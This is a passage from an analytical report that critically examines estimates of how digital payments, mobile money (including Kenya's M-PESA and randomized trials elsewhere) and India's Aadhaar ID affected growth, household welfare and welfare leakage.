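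They also see the contribution to growth as temporary, because use can't rise further once almost everybody pays digitally. A forecaster who multiplied 0.05 by today's level of use and projected the result forward for decades would be misusing that figure.

### India's states, and the cash shortage of 2016

India is the fairest single-country test of the 2016 calculation, since it came closest to the account target and had one of the largest projected gains. An 11.8 percent gain in output by 2025 would require about one extra percentage point of growth a year for eleven years. If digital payments could do that, the states that adopted them fastest should have grown faster than the others.

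The CSEP paper compared output across states before and after the launch of UPI and found no significant correlation with adoption. It concludes that digital infrastructure is useful but does not drive growth. It also cites a NASSCOM estimate that digital infrastructure contributed less than 1 percent of India's GDP in the 2022 financial year. Even that figure rests on aggressive assumptions, for instance that all the time drivers save with FASTag, an electronic toll tag, turns into output at the national average rate.

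The lack of correlation does not rule out an effect. India has fewer than 40 states and territories, and their growth rates differ for many reasons. If a payment made in one state helps a seller in another, a comparison between states misses that gain. India also introduced a national sales tax and went through the pandemic in the years after UPI's launch in 2016. The comparison does make it unlikely that UPI had a very large effect that followed adoption state by state.

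In November 2016 India's government cancelled the two largest banknotes, which made up 86 percent of cash by value, and took months to replace them. *Cash and the Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) compared districts that received new notes early with districts that had to wait. It estimated that the shortage made output about 2 percentage points lower in the last quarter of 2016 than it would otherwise have been, using the brightness of lights at night as one measure of output. The loss faded over the next few months. Districts with worse shortages also adopted cards and electronic wallets faster.

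This measures the cost of taking cash away from people who had no good substitute, rather than the gain from digital payments. But it shows how much India still depended on cash two years into the period the 2016 calculation covered.

The cash shortage also complicates studies that compare Indian districts by how heavily they adopted digital payments after 2016, as Dubey and Purnanandam did. The shortage could have both pushed a district towards digital payments and cut its output for a few months. As notes returned, output would have recovered most in the districts that had lost most, which were also the heavy adopters. A researcher whose data start in early 2017 could mistake this recovery for a benefit of digital payments. Starting the comparison well before November 2016 and following the districts for several years reduces the problem.

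### The GSMA's estimates for mobile money

The GSMA makes the strongest claims about measured effects. Its research arm describes a 2023 study as the first to establish a causal link between digital financial services and long-run growth. GSMA's *Mobile money* (2023) estimates that a 10-point rise in mobile money adoption raises GDP by 0.4 to 1.0 percent. *The Economic Impact of Mobile Money in Asia* (2025) updates the range to 0.6 to 1.0 percent. It uses that range in a simulation to estimate that by the end of 2023, countries with mobile money had a combined GDP more than $720 billion, or 1.7 percent, higher than they would have had without it.

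The $720 billion is an ex post estimate, so it deserves more weight than a projection, but it is modelled, not observed. The simulation applies an estimated effect to past adoption and subtracts the result from actual GDP. The total also changes with the data. GSMA's *Mobile money's impact on economic growth in five African markets* put the gain by 2022 at almost $600 billion, while the 2025 report puts it at around $650 billion for the same year.

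The GSMA's definition of adoption, registered accounts divided by population, allows a check on its result. By Storchi's count, customers used only 25.7 percent of registered accounts in a given month of 2025. At that rate, 10 more registered accounts per 100 people means about 2.6 more monthly active accounts. If those 10 accounts raise GDP by 0.6 to 1.0 percent, each extra active account adds between 23 and 39 percent of the country's average GDP per person every year. Counting accounts used in the past 90 days instead lowers this to between 16 and 26 percent.

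That is a lot for a service that mostly moves money between people, many of whom earn less than average. Part of it could come from gains to people who don't use the service, such as shops whose customers can now receive money from relatives in the city. But an effect this large suggests that the method also picks up other improvements in the same countries at the same time. The BIS result also suggests this, since its link with growth weakened as soon as the calculation included one such factor.

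The GSMA's figures for particular countries are higher still. Capital FM's *Mobile money fuels Kenya's economy with Sh3.1tn GDP boost* describes a GSMA study of Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya, Senegal and Tanzania, which found GDP 8 to 10 percent higher than it would have been without mobile money. These are among the countries where mobile money has done best, so the result is a poor guide to what other countries should expect. Engineering News' *New research shows mobile finance can increase national GDP* reports an older study by Vodafone, its African affiliates and UNDP, which found that GDP per person grew up to one percentage point a year faster in countries with successful mobile money services than in those without. This study has a similar but more serious problem. Because it sorted countries by success, it is impossible to tell whether mobile money helped the economy grow or a growing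 economy helped mobile money succeed.

In 2023 the GSMA used the same method to project that Ethiopia could add up to $5.3 billion to its GDP if 60 percent of adults adopted mobile money by 2030 (African Business, *High mobile money adoption could add $5.3bn to Ethiopia's GDP*, 2023). In the 2024 Findex survey, 9.5 percent of adults had a mobile money account. Reaching 60 percent would require adoption to rise by more than 8 percentage points a year, faster than ownership of all kinds of accounts grew in any of the seven countries above. If that happened, the projected gain would be about $135 a year for each new user, or 13 percent of average income. Like the 2016 figure, the projection estimates a potential gain under a condition that looks unlikely to be met.

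### Why GDP figures can't settle the question

Comparing the GDP of emerging economies in 2025 with the forecast cannot show whether the 6 percent gain occurred, because measured GDP depends on both the baseline and the gain, and neither is known.

Suppose that GDP turned out to be $58 trillion, 6 percent below the forecast baseline of $61.7 trillion. That could mean that digital finance added nothing and the forecasters were 6 percent too optimistic about everything else, or that digital finance added the full 6 percent forecast while the pandemic and other setbacks took away 11 percent. The forecasters published their baseline before the pandemic, so its errors are likely to be larger than the gain it was meant to help measure.

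Comparing countries with each other avoids the need for a forecast baseline, but the effect would be hard to detect, because a 6 percent gain by 2025 means only about half a percentage point of extra growth a year. Suppose that average growth rates typically differ between countries by 2 points for reasons unrelated to digital finance, and that a researcher compares 50 fast adopters with 50 slow ones. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.4 points between the groups, and the researcher couldn't be confident in a gap smaller than about 0.8. The comparison could therefore miss a true half-point effect, or show an effect where none exists.

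Adding more controls helps with some of this. But fast adopters also tend to have better governments and faster internet, so the controls remove part of the real effect along with the bias, as happened with the BIS estimate.

GDP can also misstate how much digital finance adds to output. When a street trader starts taking payments by phone, previously unrecorded sales leave a record, and measured output can rise even if the trader sells no more than last year. Aguilar and colleagues found that digital payment use is associated with a smaller share of informal jobs, so some of the growth they measured could be existing activity that had gone unrecorded.

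## What did mobile money change for households?

Surveys that return to the same households come much closer to isolating the effect of mobile money than national statistics do. The best known are from Kenya, where the phone company Safaricom launched M-PESA in March 2007. Customers send each other money by text message and deposit or withdraw cash through agents, who are often shopkeepers. After four years, about 70 percent of Kenyan adults had signed up, and the country had about 28,000 M-PESA agents and little more than 1,000 bank branches.

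### Help in a bad month

Many Kenyan families have some members working in town and others on the farm. Before M-PESA, people usually carried money home themselves or sent it with a friend or a bus driver. Jack and Suri (2014), in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*, found that the money travelled more than 200 kilometres on average. Taking it in person cost at least 400 shillings (about $5) in bus fare. A bus courier charged about 145 shillings and the postal bank about 184, while sending money through M-PESA cost about 51.

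Jack and Suri built a small model to show why lower transfer costs matter. In it, three people agree to help each other when one of them loses income, and each transfer has a fixed cost. If that cost is $5, sending $5 to a relative who has lost a few days' pay is not worthwhile. When the cost falls to less than a dollar, small transfers become worthwhile and more relatives can contribute. The model therefore predicts that, after losing income, M-PESA users will cut their spending less than non-users and receive more money from more people.

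To test this, Jack and Suri used data from about 2,300 households, each interviewed twice between 2008 and 2010. The share of households with an M-PESA user rose from 43 to 70 percent between the interviews. Households reported any unexpected event in the previous six months that had reduced their income, such as a lost job or a failed crop. Jack and Suri then compared how much these shocks changed consumption in households with and without M-PESA, allowing for each household's usual level of consumption.

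A shock cut consumption per person by about 7 percent in households without M-PESA but did not measurably reduce it in households that used the service. The 7 percent drop is only marginally significant, but the evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger. Users were also better educated and more likely to have bank accounts, which could have protected them even without M-PESA. But when Jack and Suri estimated the loss for non-users who resembled users in these ways, the loss was larger, at 10 percent, so these differences don't explain the gap.

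The effect was concentrated among the poorest three-fifths of households, because richer ones could already cope. Neither group measurably cut its food consumption. Households without M-PESA were instead less likely to spend on education when someone fell ill.

The evidence on transfers fits the model. After a shock, M-PESA users were about 13 percentage points more likely than non-users to receive money from relatives or friends, and they received it from more people. When Jack and Suri adjusted for the money received, M-PESA's protective effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant, as expected if the transfers produced the protection.

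Households that chose M-PESA may still have been better at coping in ways the survey didn't record. Jack and Suri therefore repeated the comparison using the number of agents near each household, which the household did not choose. Having more agents within one or two kilometres gave more protection, but the effect was weaker at five kilometres and absent at twenty. They also checked farm surveys from 1997 to 2007 and found that places that later gained many agents had been no better at coping with poor rainfall.

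This is strong evidence that M-PESA worked as insurance, but insurance mostly moves money from a relative who is doing well to one who isn't. Among households that had suffered no shock, taking up M-PESA did not measurably change consumption. The saving on travel is a real gain, but it may not show up in GDP. A bus ticket counts as output, so when a family stops buying tickets to deliver cash, GDP falls by the price of the tickets unless the family spends the money on something else.

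### From extra agents to 194,000 households

In a longer follow-up published in *Science* in 2016, *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, Suri and Jack looked for a lasting rise in consumption. By the last survey, in 2014, 96 percent of Kenyan households used mobile money, so too few non-users were left for a useful comparison. Suri and Jack compared households by the increase in the number of agents within a kilometre of their homes between 2008 and 2010. The average increase was 4.7 agents, but just over half of the households had no increase, and a quarter had an increase of six or more.

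A fifth or sixth agent nearby can help because agents often run out of money, and customers can then make their transactions with another agent. Nearly a third of the agents that Jack and Suri surveyed in 2010 ran out of electronic balances at least every two weeks, and about a sixth ran out of cash.

The core of the calculation is a regression:

outcome in 2014 = b × (increase in nearby agents, 2008 to 2010) + adjustments for the household head's age and sex + average for the local area

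The last term limits the comparison to households in the same administrative area, which has about 3,000 households on average, so a rich district with many agents can't produce the result by itself. The coefficient b is the change in the outcome for each extra agent.

| Change for each extra agent | All households | Headed by a man | Headed by a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person in 2014 | +1.2% | +0.9% | +3.1% |
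| Growth in consumption per person, 2008 to 2014 | −0.3% | −0.5% | +1.4% |
| Share living on less than $1.25 a day | −0.7 points | −0.6 points | −1.5 points |

The first two rows give different estimates for a household with the average increase of 4.7 agents. In the first, its consumption was 5.6 percent higher in 2014. In the second, its consumption grew 1.4 percent less than it would have otherwise, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate could be too high if the households that gained agents were already richer in 2008. The second removes any such difference, but it could also hide part of the real gain, since M-PESA had been running for more than a year when the 2008 survey took place. Both rows show a gain for households headed by women, but only the first shows one for households in general.

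The headcount comes from the third row. Suri and Jack explain the steps in the article's supplement. Each extra agent lowered the share of households in extreme poverty by 0.7 percentage points, so 4.7 agents lowered it by 3.3 points. They then took the number of households in the 2009 census and subtracted those in Nairobi and the far north, which the 2014 survey didn't cover. They took off another 17 percent to allow for households that had dropped out of the study. The total implies that about 5.9 million households were left:

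0.007 × 4.7 × 5.9 million ≈ 194,000 households

The 194,000 households are about 2 percent of Kenyan households, according to the published article. The figure is an estimate of how many more households would have been poor in 2014 if the extra agents had never opened. It therefore includes households that M-PESA kept from becoming poor, which Suri and Jack thought was the main effect for households headed by women.

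They called the figure a lower bound because they had assumed no effect in the places and households they subtracted. But the figure could also be too high. The regression's margin of error alone gives a range of roughly 85,000 to 300,000. The 4.7 is also an average for the sample, not for Kenya. Gubbins (2017) points out in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* that the original survey deliberately included more places with many agents, and that 64.5 percent of its households were urban, more than double the national share. Rural Kenya probably gained fewer agents per household, so using the sample average there would overstate the total.

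Suri and Jack also estimated that M-PESA led 185,000 women to make business or retail their main occupation, but the evidence for this is weaker. They adjusted their significance tests because testing many outcomes can produce apparent effects by chance. The fall in poverty and the move out of farming remained significant after the adjustment, but the move into business and the rise in financial savings did not. Households' physical assets did not increase.

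### The critics of the Kenyan estimate

Many development agencies repeated the 194,000 figure. Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019) argued in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development* that it was unreliable. They questioned whether M-PESA caused the gain and argued that Suri and Jack had left out some costs. Suri and Jack do not seem to have published a reply, though parts of their article and supplement are relevant to the objections.

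The most serious objection to the causal claim, which Bateman and colleagues make in a summary of their article, is that wealthier customers attract agents, so a study of agent numbers will find more wealth where there are more agents. Suri and Jack had some evidence against this. Safaricom had so many applications from would-be agents that it could not select them by location, and it did not know where most of its agents were. The growth in agents also had no consistent relationship with households' initial wealth or education, or with food consumption in 2007.

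That defence applies better to the company's choices than to the agents' own. People applying to be agents needed internet access, a bank account and about $1,200 to invest, so they probably lived in the more prosperous parts of any area. Gubbins also noticed that agent numbers grew faster where more households had bank accounts in 2008. These points leave some doubt about the size of the effect, but they don't show that it is zero.

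Bateman and colleagues also object that the study had no control group, that its sample was small and that too many households dropped out. The first objection is overstated, because the study used households that gained no agents as a comparison group, though they too had access to M-PESA. The sample of 1,593 households was large enough to detect the fall in poverty. Dropout is a fair worry, since 35 percent of the households outside Nairobi had left the study by 2014, but Suri and Jack got similar results for consumption and poverty when they repeated the analysis in villages where only 17 percent had left.

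The other objections concern what the study left out, beginning with business failure. Bateman and colleagues cite a survey by Kenya's statistics bureau in which almost 46 percent of small firms closed within a year. But the study's 2014 survey was done four years after the growth in agents. If a woman's shop had failed by then, the study's average already included her household's lower consumption. The omission matters more for the claim about women's occupations, which doesn't cover how long their businesses lasted.

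Displacement is harder to dismiss, because the study has no data that could rule it out. A woman who opens a stall with money sent through M-PESA may take customers from a neighbour. Because Suri and Jack compared households in the same area, the neighbour's loss would inflate the measured gain, and therefore the estimated number of households lifted out of poverty.

The study's main results also leave out debt. M-Shwari, a banking service that works through M-PESA and offers small loans, had more than 15 million accounts by the time Bateman and colleagues wrote. A household that borrows to buy food or to gamble will show higher consumption in a survey until it has to repay. The critics cite news reports and warnings from industry analysts that many Kenyans were borrowing too much. These reports and warnings are reason for concern, but they don't show that households near more agents borrowed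 more.

Bateman and colleagues also argue that Safaricom's profits, $620 million in 2019, go mostly to wealthy investors abroad. This affects who gains from M-PESA, but it doesn't undermine the consumption estimate, which already reflects what households have left after paying fees. It matters for a forecast because dividends paid to foreigners count toward Kenya's GDP but not toward Kenyans' income.

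They also argue that M-PESA helps people with well-off relatives more than people whose relatives are all poor. This is plausible given how the insurance works, and evidence from Uganda supports it.

### Three trials outside Kenya

Since the Kenyan studies, researchers have run several randomized trials, whose results don't depend on why agents opened where they did. In Mozambique, Batista and Vicente studied 102 rural areas that had no mobile money agents. They used a lottery to choose which areas would get an agent, along with a community play and meeting to show how the service worked. In each chosen area, 16 people also got help and payments to open accounts. The control areas give a closer picture of life without mobile money than any Kenyan household does.

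Batista and Vicente (2023), in *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa*, found that rural households used the service, received more remittances and were better off. As in Kenya, the benefit was largest when a village flooded or a household suffered a setback. But more people left the villages, farm activity declined and investment fell, especially in agriculture.

The fall in farming is not necessarily a loss to the country. If a son moves to the city because he can now easily send money home, the farm has fewer workers and the family may choose to live partly on his wages. He may produce more than he did in the village, but a village survey does not measure his work in the city. Batista and Vicente suggest that mobile money could speed up urbanization.

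The trial in Bangladesh by Lee, Morduch and colleagues studied poor rural households and their relatives who had moved to the city, so the families already had someone to send them money. The researchers gave some of the families training and technical help to use mobile money. According to the summary in *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poor Rural Households* (Wieser, Bruhn and colleagues, 2019), these families used mobile money more, the migrants sent more home, rural consumption rose and poverty fell. Phones were not an obstacle, since 99 percent of the sample had access to one. The results show what mobile money can do for families who need it, but forecasters can't assume the same effects for everyone.

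Wieser and colleagues' own trial tested mobile money on a much less promising population, in poor and remote parts of northern Uganda. The researchers randomly divided 658 areas into two equal groups. In early 2017, a firm working for the phone company Airtel tried to recruit agents in one group but not the other. The firm did not help households sign up.

Only 35 percent of the chosen areas got an agent. The share was 46 percent in areas that Airtel considered commercially promising and 24 percent in the rest. Many other agents set up within a kilometre of a chosen area, so the share of households that gained access was somewhat higher. The researchers interviewed about 9,000 households in early 2018, about seven months to a year after the agents started work.

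Wieser and colleagues found no increase in mobile money use, savings or remittances. In the more promising areas, the cost of collecting remittances fell by 76 percent for households that received them, and food security improved. But neither result was statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. They found no robust effect on self-employment outside farming.

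These are intention-to-treat effects, so the limited rollout of agents explains part of the disappointing result. But households also had little reason to use the agents who did come. Only 28 percent owned a phone, compared with 69 percent in the Kenyan survey, and only 15 percent received money from outside the household, compared with 40 percent. VoxDev's *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households* (2023) reports that 44 percent of households not using mobile money said they didn't have enough money, and 27 percent said they had no need for it.

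The Ugandan result also changed between versions. In June 2019, Wieser and colleagues reported on 331 areas and more than 4,500 households. Bruhn and Wieser (2019) summarised the findings in a public trial registry. They reported that in more remote areas, the new agents had raised non-farm self-employment from 3.4 to 6.4 percent and cut the share of households with very low food security from 62.9 to 47.2 percent. According to a World Bank blog post, poor rural households had benefited. The December 2022 version, which covers about twice as many areas and households, no longer supports those claims. A forecaster who used the 2019 gain per user would have relied on a number the researchers later dropped.

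The table sets out the main differences between the longer Kenyan study and the three trials.

| | Kenya | Mozambique | Bangladesh | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | More new agents nearby, or fewer | Lottery among rural areas | Lottery among families with a migrant | Lottery among remote areas |
| What people received | Extra agents | Agent, demonstrations, help and payments to join | Training and technical help | Agents, in 35% of chosen areas |
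| Use of mobile money | Nearly universal by 2014 | Rose | Rose | No increase |
| Living standards | Less extreme poverty; average consumption unclear | Better, mostly after shocks | Higher rural consumption, less poverty | No robust change |

The successful trials offered more help and also worked with people who had more use for the service, so either difference could explain their results. Wieser and colleagues conclude that agents alone aren't enough and that households need additional support. That may be right, but training would probably do less for households that have no relative in the city with money to send.

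Mobile money may help households even when they rarely use it. The average Ugandan household received 0.05 transfers a month, or about 0.6 a year, and VoxDev reports 0.3 to 0.7 a year for the villages in Mozambique. Transfers that act as insurance can be rare and still matter a great deal in the month they arrive. In Uganda, though, transfers were just as rare in the areas chosen for new agents as in the other areas, so the agents gave people no extra insurance.

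### Which effects recur, and did the forecasts count them?

The best-supported effects of mobile money are that families send more money and recipients cope better with setbacks. Recipients coped better in both Kenya and Mozambique, and remittances also rose in Bangladesh. Migration rose in Mozambique but not measurably in the longer Kenyan study. Some people moved out of farming in both Kenya and Mozambique.

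Studies haven't consistently found that mobile money increases investment. Physical assets didn't grow in Kenya, farm investment fell in Mozambique, and non-farm self-employment didn't change robustly in Uganda. Some products designed to encourage investment have had better results. *Improving access to savings through mobile money* (2019) describes a trial in which a savings product for farmers in Mozambique led them to use more modern inputs. In Uganda, a trial found that women's businesses earned more when lenders paid loans into mobile money accounts instead of in cash, so that relatives had less chance to claim a share. But Fiala, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "Resisting Social Pressure in the Household Using Mobile Money"*, found signs that most participants had not been assigned by the lottery procedure the researchers had registered.

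These findings cast some doubt on the 2016 forecast by Manyika and colleagues. More than half of India's projected 11.8 percent gain was expected to come from new bank deposits that would fund loans to small firms. Mobile money led more Kenyan households to open bank accounts, and savings rose in Mozambique, but the Ugandan households saved no more than before. None of the four studies found that easier payments by themselves led households to invest more. However, the studies followed households, so they can't show whether banks lent the extra deposits to larger firms.

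The other large item in the forecast for India was lower costs for businesses and banks, worth 3.1 percent of GDP. These studies barely test it because they did not measure what banks or established firms spend on handling cash. Bateman and colleagues cite a model by Beck and co-authors in which M-PESA makes it easier for Kenyan firms to buy on credit, adding up to half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. The forecast relied on this kind of effect, but the figure is a model estimate.

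UNDP's 2023 estimate included the income that households keep because help reaches them quickly in a crisis, so it is closer to the household evidence on this point. Manyika and colleagues counted no gain from such help or from migration, though migration could raise GDP if mobile money lets more people take better-paid work in cities.

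## Did digital ID cut welfare losses as its cost-benefit study assumed?

India's digital ID, Aadhaar, is a 12-digit number linked to a resident's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. In January 2009 the government created the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) to issue it, largely to reduce waste in welfare programmes. It did not first compare the costs and benefits. *What is the cost?* (Ramanathan, 2013) reports that when the planning minister was asked in parliament about a cost-benefit study in 2010, he replied only that the benefits "should far outweigh the cost".

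*A cost-benefit analysis of Aadhaar* (2012), from India's National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP), put the government's internal rate of return on Aadhaar at 52.85 percent a year after inflation. This is the return on one project, so we can infer little about GDP from it. But it is easier to check than most forecasts, because NIPFP published a leakage rate for every programme it expected Aadhaar to improve. McKinsey had assumed that digital payment would end leakage altogether. NIPFP was more cautious and set out to count only the money lost to identity problems, chiefly "ghosts" (recipients who don't exist) and duplicates (people who collect twice).

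### The grain calculation

The largest item is the Public Distribution System, which sells subsidised food through local ration shops. Each household has a ration card, and the government sends each shop enough grain for the cards registered there. If some of those cards belong to nobody, the dealer can sell the grain sent for them on the open market.

A government report from 2005 found that 58 percent of subsidised grain never reached the people it was meant for, and it put the part going to ghost cards at 16.67 percent. NIPFP used only the second figure, since an ID check can't stop someone stealing grain from a warehouse. It then took off a quarter, to allow for improvements since the report, which left 12.5 percent. The food subsidy was 58,500 crore rupees in 2010–11 (a crore is 10 million), and NIPFP removed 30 percent of it as back-end costs that never reach consumers:

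58,500 crore × 0.70 × 0.125 ≈ 5,100 crore rupees a year

That was a little under $1 billion at 2012 exchange rates. The appendix starts from a slightly different base, 45,000 crore, which gives about 5,600 crore. Only the larger figure reproduces the yearly benefits in NIPFP's results, so the researchers probably used it.

The study had no estimate of ghost beneficiaries for subsidised kerosene, 38 percent of which went astray. It assumed that ghosts accounted for the same share of the loss as they did for grain, then again reduced the result by a quarter, to reach 8.3 percent of all subsidised kerosene.

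### From grain to 52.85 percent

NIPFP made similar calculations for the other programmes. It assumed that Aadhaar would cover 2 percent of participants in 2012–13, 40 percent in 2016–17 and everyone from 2018–19. The table shows the projected benefits in the final year.

| Programme | Share assumed recoverable | Basis | Benefit in 2020–21, crore rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain and kerosene rations | 12.5% and 8.3% | 2005 government report, adjusted | 11,155 |
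| Fertiliser subsidy | 7% | Assumed, with rations and the job scheme as a guide | 3,710 |
| Wages in the rural job scheme | 12% | Local audits, adjusted | 3,566 |
| School meals, teachers' pay, books and uniforms | 10% | Assumed | 2,917 |
| Cooking-gas subsidy | 10% | Assumed to be similar to rations | 1,607 |
| Pensions, scholarships and other payments | 7% | Assumed | 1,074 |
| Rural housing grants | 10% | Assumed | 1,071 |
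| Total | | | 25,100 |

About 41 percent of the total comes from programmes for which NIPFP had no usable estimate of ghosts or duplicates. The evidence on the job scheme, which offers rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year, was also weak. Local audits had found leakage ranging from 5 to almost 80 percent. The researchers divided the states into three equal groups and assumed leakage of 35, 15 and 5 percent. This gave an average of about 18 percent, which they lowered to 12.

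Some of the projected savings also required more than an ID. Most of the education savings were in teachers' pay, because NIPFP assumed that 10 percent of teachers were absent and that Aadhaar would recover 10 percent of the salary bill. Fingerprint records can show that a teacher was absent, but the state recovers money only if it then docks the teacher's pay. For fertiliser, the government would first have had to decide which farmers qualified and build a database of them.

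The rate of return is high in large part because early spending is modest and benefits rise sharply after 2016. Costs total about 37,200 crore over eleven years, and benefits total about 109,800 crore. (NIPFP calls the cost figure a net present value, but it is the undiscounted sum of the yearly costs.)

If every benefit in NIPFP's yearly figures had been half as large and the costs unchanged, the return would still have been about 20 percent, which is good for a public project. At a third of the projected benefits, it would have been about zero. The leakage rates could therefore have been much too high without making Aadhaar a bad investment for the treasury.

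### Khera's critique

Three months later, the economist Reetika Khera argued in the main critique, *A 'Cost-Benefit' Analysis of UID* (2013), that NIPFP's estimated benefits came almost entirely from assumptions. The 2005 report on rations used data from 1997 to 2001 and counted any cards in excess of the number of households as ghosts, though several families living under one roof may each have taken out a card. For pensions, NIPFP assumed that Aadhaar could save 7 percent, but Khera pointed to public audits in Andhra Pradesh that had found irregularities of all kinds in only about 2 percent of payments.

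For the job scheme, Khera disputed how digital ID would reduce losses. By then the government was paying most wages into bank accounts, which left three ways to steal them. Officials could collude with bank staff to claim pay for work nobody did, force workers to hand over cash after withdrawing it, or secretly operate a worker's account. A fingerprint check at the bank stops only the last method, and she warned that officials who lost it might turn to the others.

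She also asked what Aadhaar should be compared with. Tamil Nadu had computerised its ration records and lost only 4 percent of its grain in 2009–10. Chhattisgarh had cut its losses from 50 to 10 percent in five years with computers and other reforms, without Aadhaar. If a state can get most of the gain more cheaply in other ways, only the rest of the gain should be credited to Aadhaar. Apart from its one-off deduction of a quarter, NIPFP assumed that the welfare system would never improve without Aadhaar.

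Finally, Khera noted that UIDAI funded a project by the NIPFP group, and asked whether it had in effect sponsored the study. The government had already told parliament that it had. According to *Utility of UID* (2012), a ministerial answer in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, UIDAI awarded the study to NIPFP in July 2011, and NIPFP submitted its findings in March 2012, eight months before the published version appeared. Ramanathan reports that UIDAI's chairman, Nandan Nilekani, nevertheless described it in Washington in 2013 as "an independent study".

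The researchers replied in the same journal with *Response to 'A Cost-Benefit Analysis of UID'* (Chandrashekaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2013). As Ramanathan and Khera quote them, they said they had carefully pointed out the study's limitations and that nationally representative studies of leakage did not exist. They argued that their question, whether Aadhaar's benefits exceeded its costs, did not require a comparison with other technologies. They accepted that the study should preferably have disclosed the link with UIDAI, but noted that it was public on the group's website. One of them, Patnaik, had already written in a newspaper article, *Identify this* (2012), that UIDAI would solve only two problems, payments to people who don't exist and repeated payments to the same person, and that missing data was the main obstacle to a good analysis.

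Khera (2013), in *On the NIPFP Response*, replied that several sources were weaker than they looked. For housing grants, NIPFP had relied on a newspaper report, a press release and a short brief that itself cited the newspaper report. She also found that NIPFP had budgeted too little to connect each fingerprint machine. At a likely price of one rupee per check, the 1,200 rupees budgeted per year would pay for 100 checks a month, too few for a ration shop.

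Khera had the stronger case on the evidence, and the researchers hardly disputed it. The study's unsupported assumption could still have been right, but in 2013 nobody had measured how biometric checks affected rations.

### Fingerprint checks in Jharkhand

India linked its programmes to Aadhaar faster than NIPFP had assumed, which was 40 percent by 2016–17. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, cite a survey of the system from that year in which 72 percent of ration accounts, 79 percent of job scheme accounts and 82 percent of cooking-gas accounts had an Aadhaar number attached. Attaching a number can expose a duplicate on a list, but it doesn't show who collects the grain.

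The same three economists tested the next step in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. The state government was about to put fingerprint readers in its ration shops, and it let the researchers choose at random which 87 of 132 sub-districts would get them first. The other 45 got them about nine months later. The sample represented 15.1 million people in 3.3 million households. Cardholders in the chosen areas had to link their card to Aadhaar and scan a finger each time they collected their ration. The researchers measured leakage by comparing what the government sent to the shops with what households said they had received.

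Fingerprint checks alone did not reduce government spending or leakage. They raised the cost to households of collecting their rations by 17 percent, partly because more trips to the shop ended without any grain. They also cut some people off. In a reply to critics, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar estimated that exclusion rose by 2.4 percent, with the increase concentrated among households that had not linked their cards when the checks began.

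The checks failed to save money because the government kept sending each shop the full allotment for every registered card, whether or not anyone had collected the grain. Dealers who had been selling leftover grain could continue to do so, though the machines recorded that grain as still in the shop. By June 2017, the records showed the average dealer in the early areas holding more than 7.7 tonnes of grain, about a month's worth, but much of it was no longer there.

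The trial's own survey data, as Drèze, Khera and Somanchi read them, also show that at most 3 percent of ration cards were fake. If fake cards drew an average ration, removing all of them would save at most 3 percent of the grain, about a quarter of the 12.5 percent NIPFP assumed. The comparison is a little unfair to NIPFP, since Jharkhand is one state and may have removed some fake cards before the trial by digitising its card lists. Replacing 12.5 percent with 3 percent in NIPFP's yearly figures for grain and kerosene, and changing nothing else, lowers the rate of return from 52.85 to roughly 35 percent.

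The remaining leakage in Jharkhand, around 20 percent of the grain, came mostly from dealers who gave real customers less than their full ration, or told them there was none and recorded a sale anyway. Fingerprint checks do little to prevent the first practice, which Muralidharan and colleagues call "quantity fraud", because a customer who needs the food will scan a finger for 20 kilograms and accept 18.

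### When the government used the records

In July 2017 the state began to use the fingerprint records to decide how much grain to send, a step it called reconciliation. If a shop's records showed that it should have 5 tonnes left, the state sent 5 tonnes less the next month. Reconciliation started everywhere at once, so the early areas had 11 months of unexplained stock on their books and the late areas had two.

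The government's shipments fell sharply, and households bore part of the cut. The first two rows of the table come from the trial paper. The last two come from multiplying the first two together and do not appear in the paper.

| | Late areas (two months of records) | Early areas (11 months of records) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in grain sent to shops | 19% | 37% |
| Share of that fall borne by households | 22% | 34% |
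| Households' loss, as a share of earlier shipments | 4% | 13% |
| Implied fall in leakage, as a share of earlier shipments | 15% | 24% |

Both figures in the last row exceed the 12.5 percent that NIPFP assumed Aadhaar could recover. Taken alone, the 15 percent in the late areas gives a realized share of about 120 percent, which would make NIPFP's grain estimate look slightly low.

The 24 percent can't be a lasting monthly saving, because total leakage before the reform was only about 20 percent. To cover the difference, dealers must have handed out grain that they already had in stock or bought elsewhere, so the state was partly recovering past losses. The late areas' figure is a better guide to the lasting saving because they had only two months of stock to recover, but it also includes some recovered losses.

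The policy's effects also largely faded within three months. Dealers and customers complained, the state granted exemptions, and it suspended the policy after four months. Even if leakage in the late areas had stayed 15 percent lower for all four months and then returned to its old level, the average reduction over a year would be about 5 percent. The state restarted reconciliation in August 2018, after the period covered by the researchers' data.

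NIPFP also expected the savings to come from removing beneficiaries who didn't exist, but most came from withholding grain that dealers couldn't account for. Aadhaar supplied the sales records for this, but any reliable ones would have worked.

NIPFP's calculation did not account for legitimate beneficiaries losing benefits. Shipment data alone would have shown a 37 percent saving in the early areas, but a third of that was food that entitled households had lost. Drèze and colleagues note that an additional 1.6 million people in these areas, 13 percent of beneficiaries, received nothing in the first month. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar 2025), the published version of the study, estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

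### Was it "pain without gain"?

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi accepted most of these results but objected to how the researchers had presented them. The lottery applied only to the fingerprint checks, which did not reduce leakage. The evidence that leakage fell comes from comparing the months before and after July 2017. Yet in newspaper articles and on social media, the researchers had said that requiring Aadhaar lowered leakage, alongside a paper title containing the word "experimental". Drèze and colleagues described the policy, which collapsed within four months, as a "temporary recovery of past leakages" and still saw the whole episode as harm without benefit. Two of them had visited villages where people did not know why a month's rations had not arrived.

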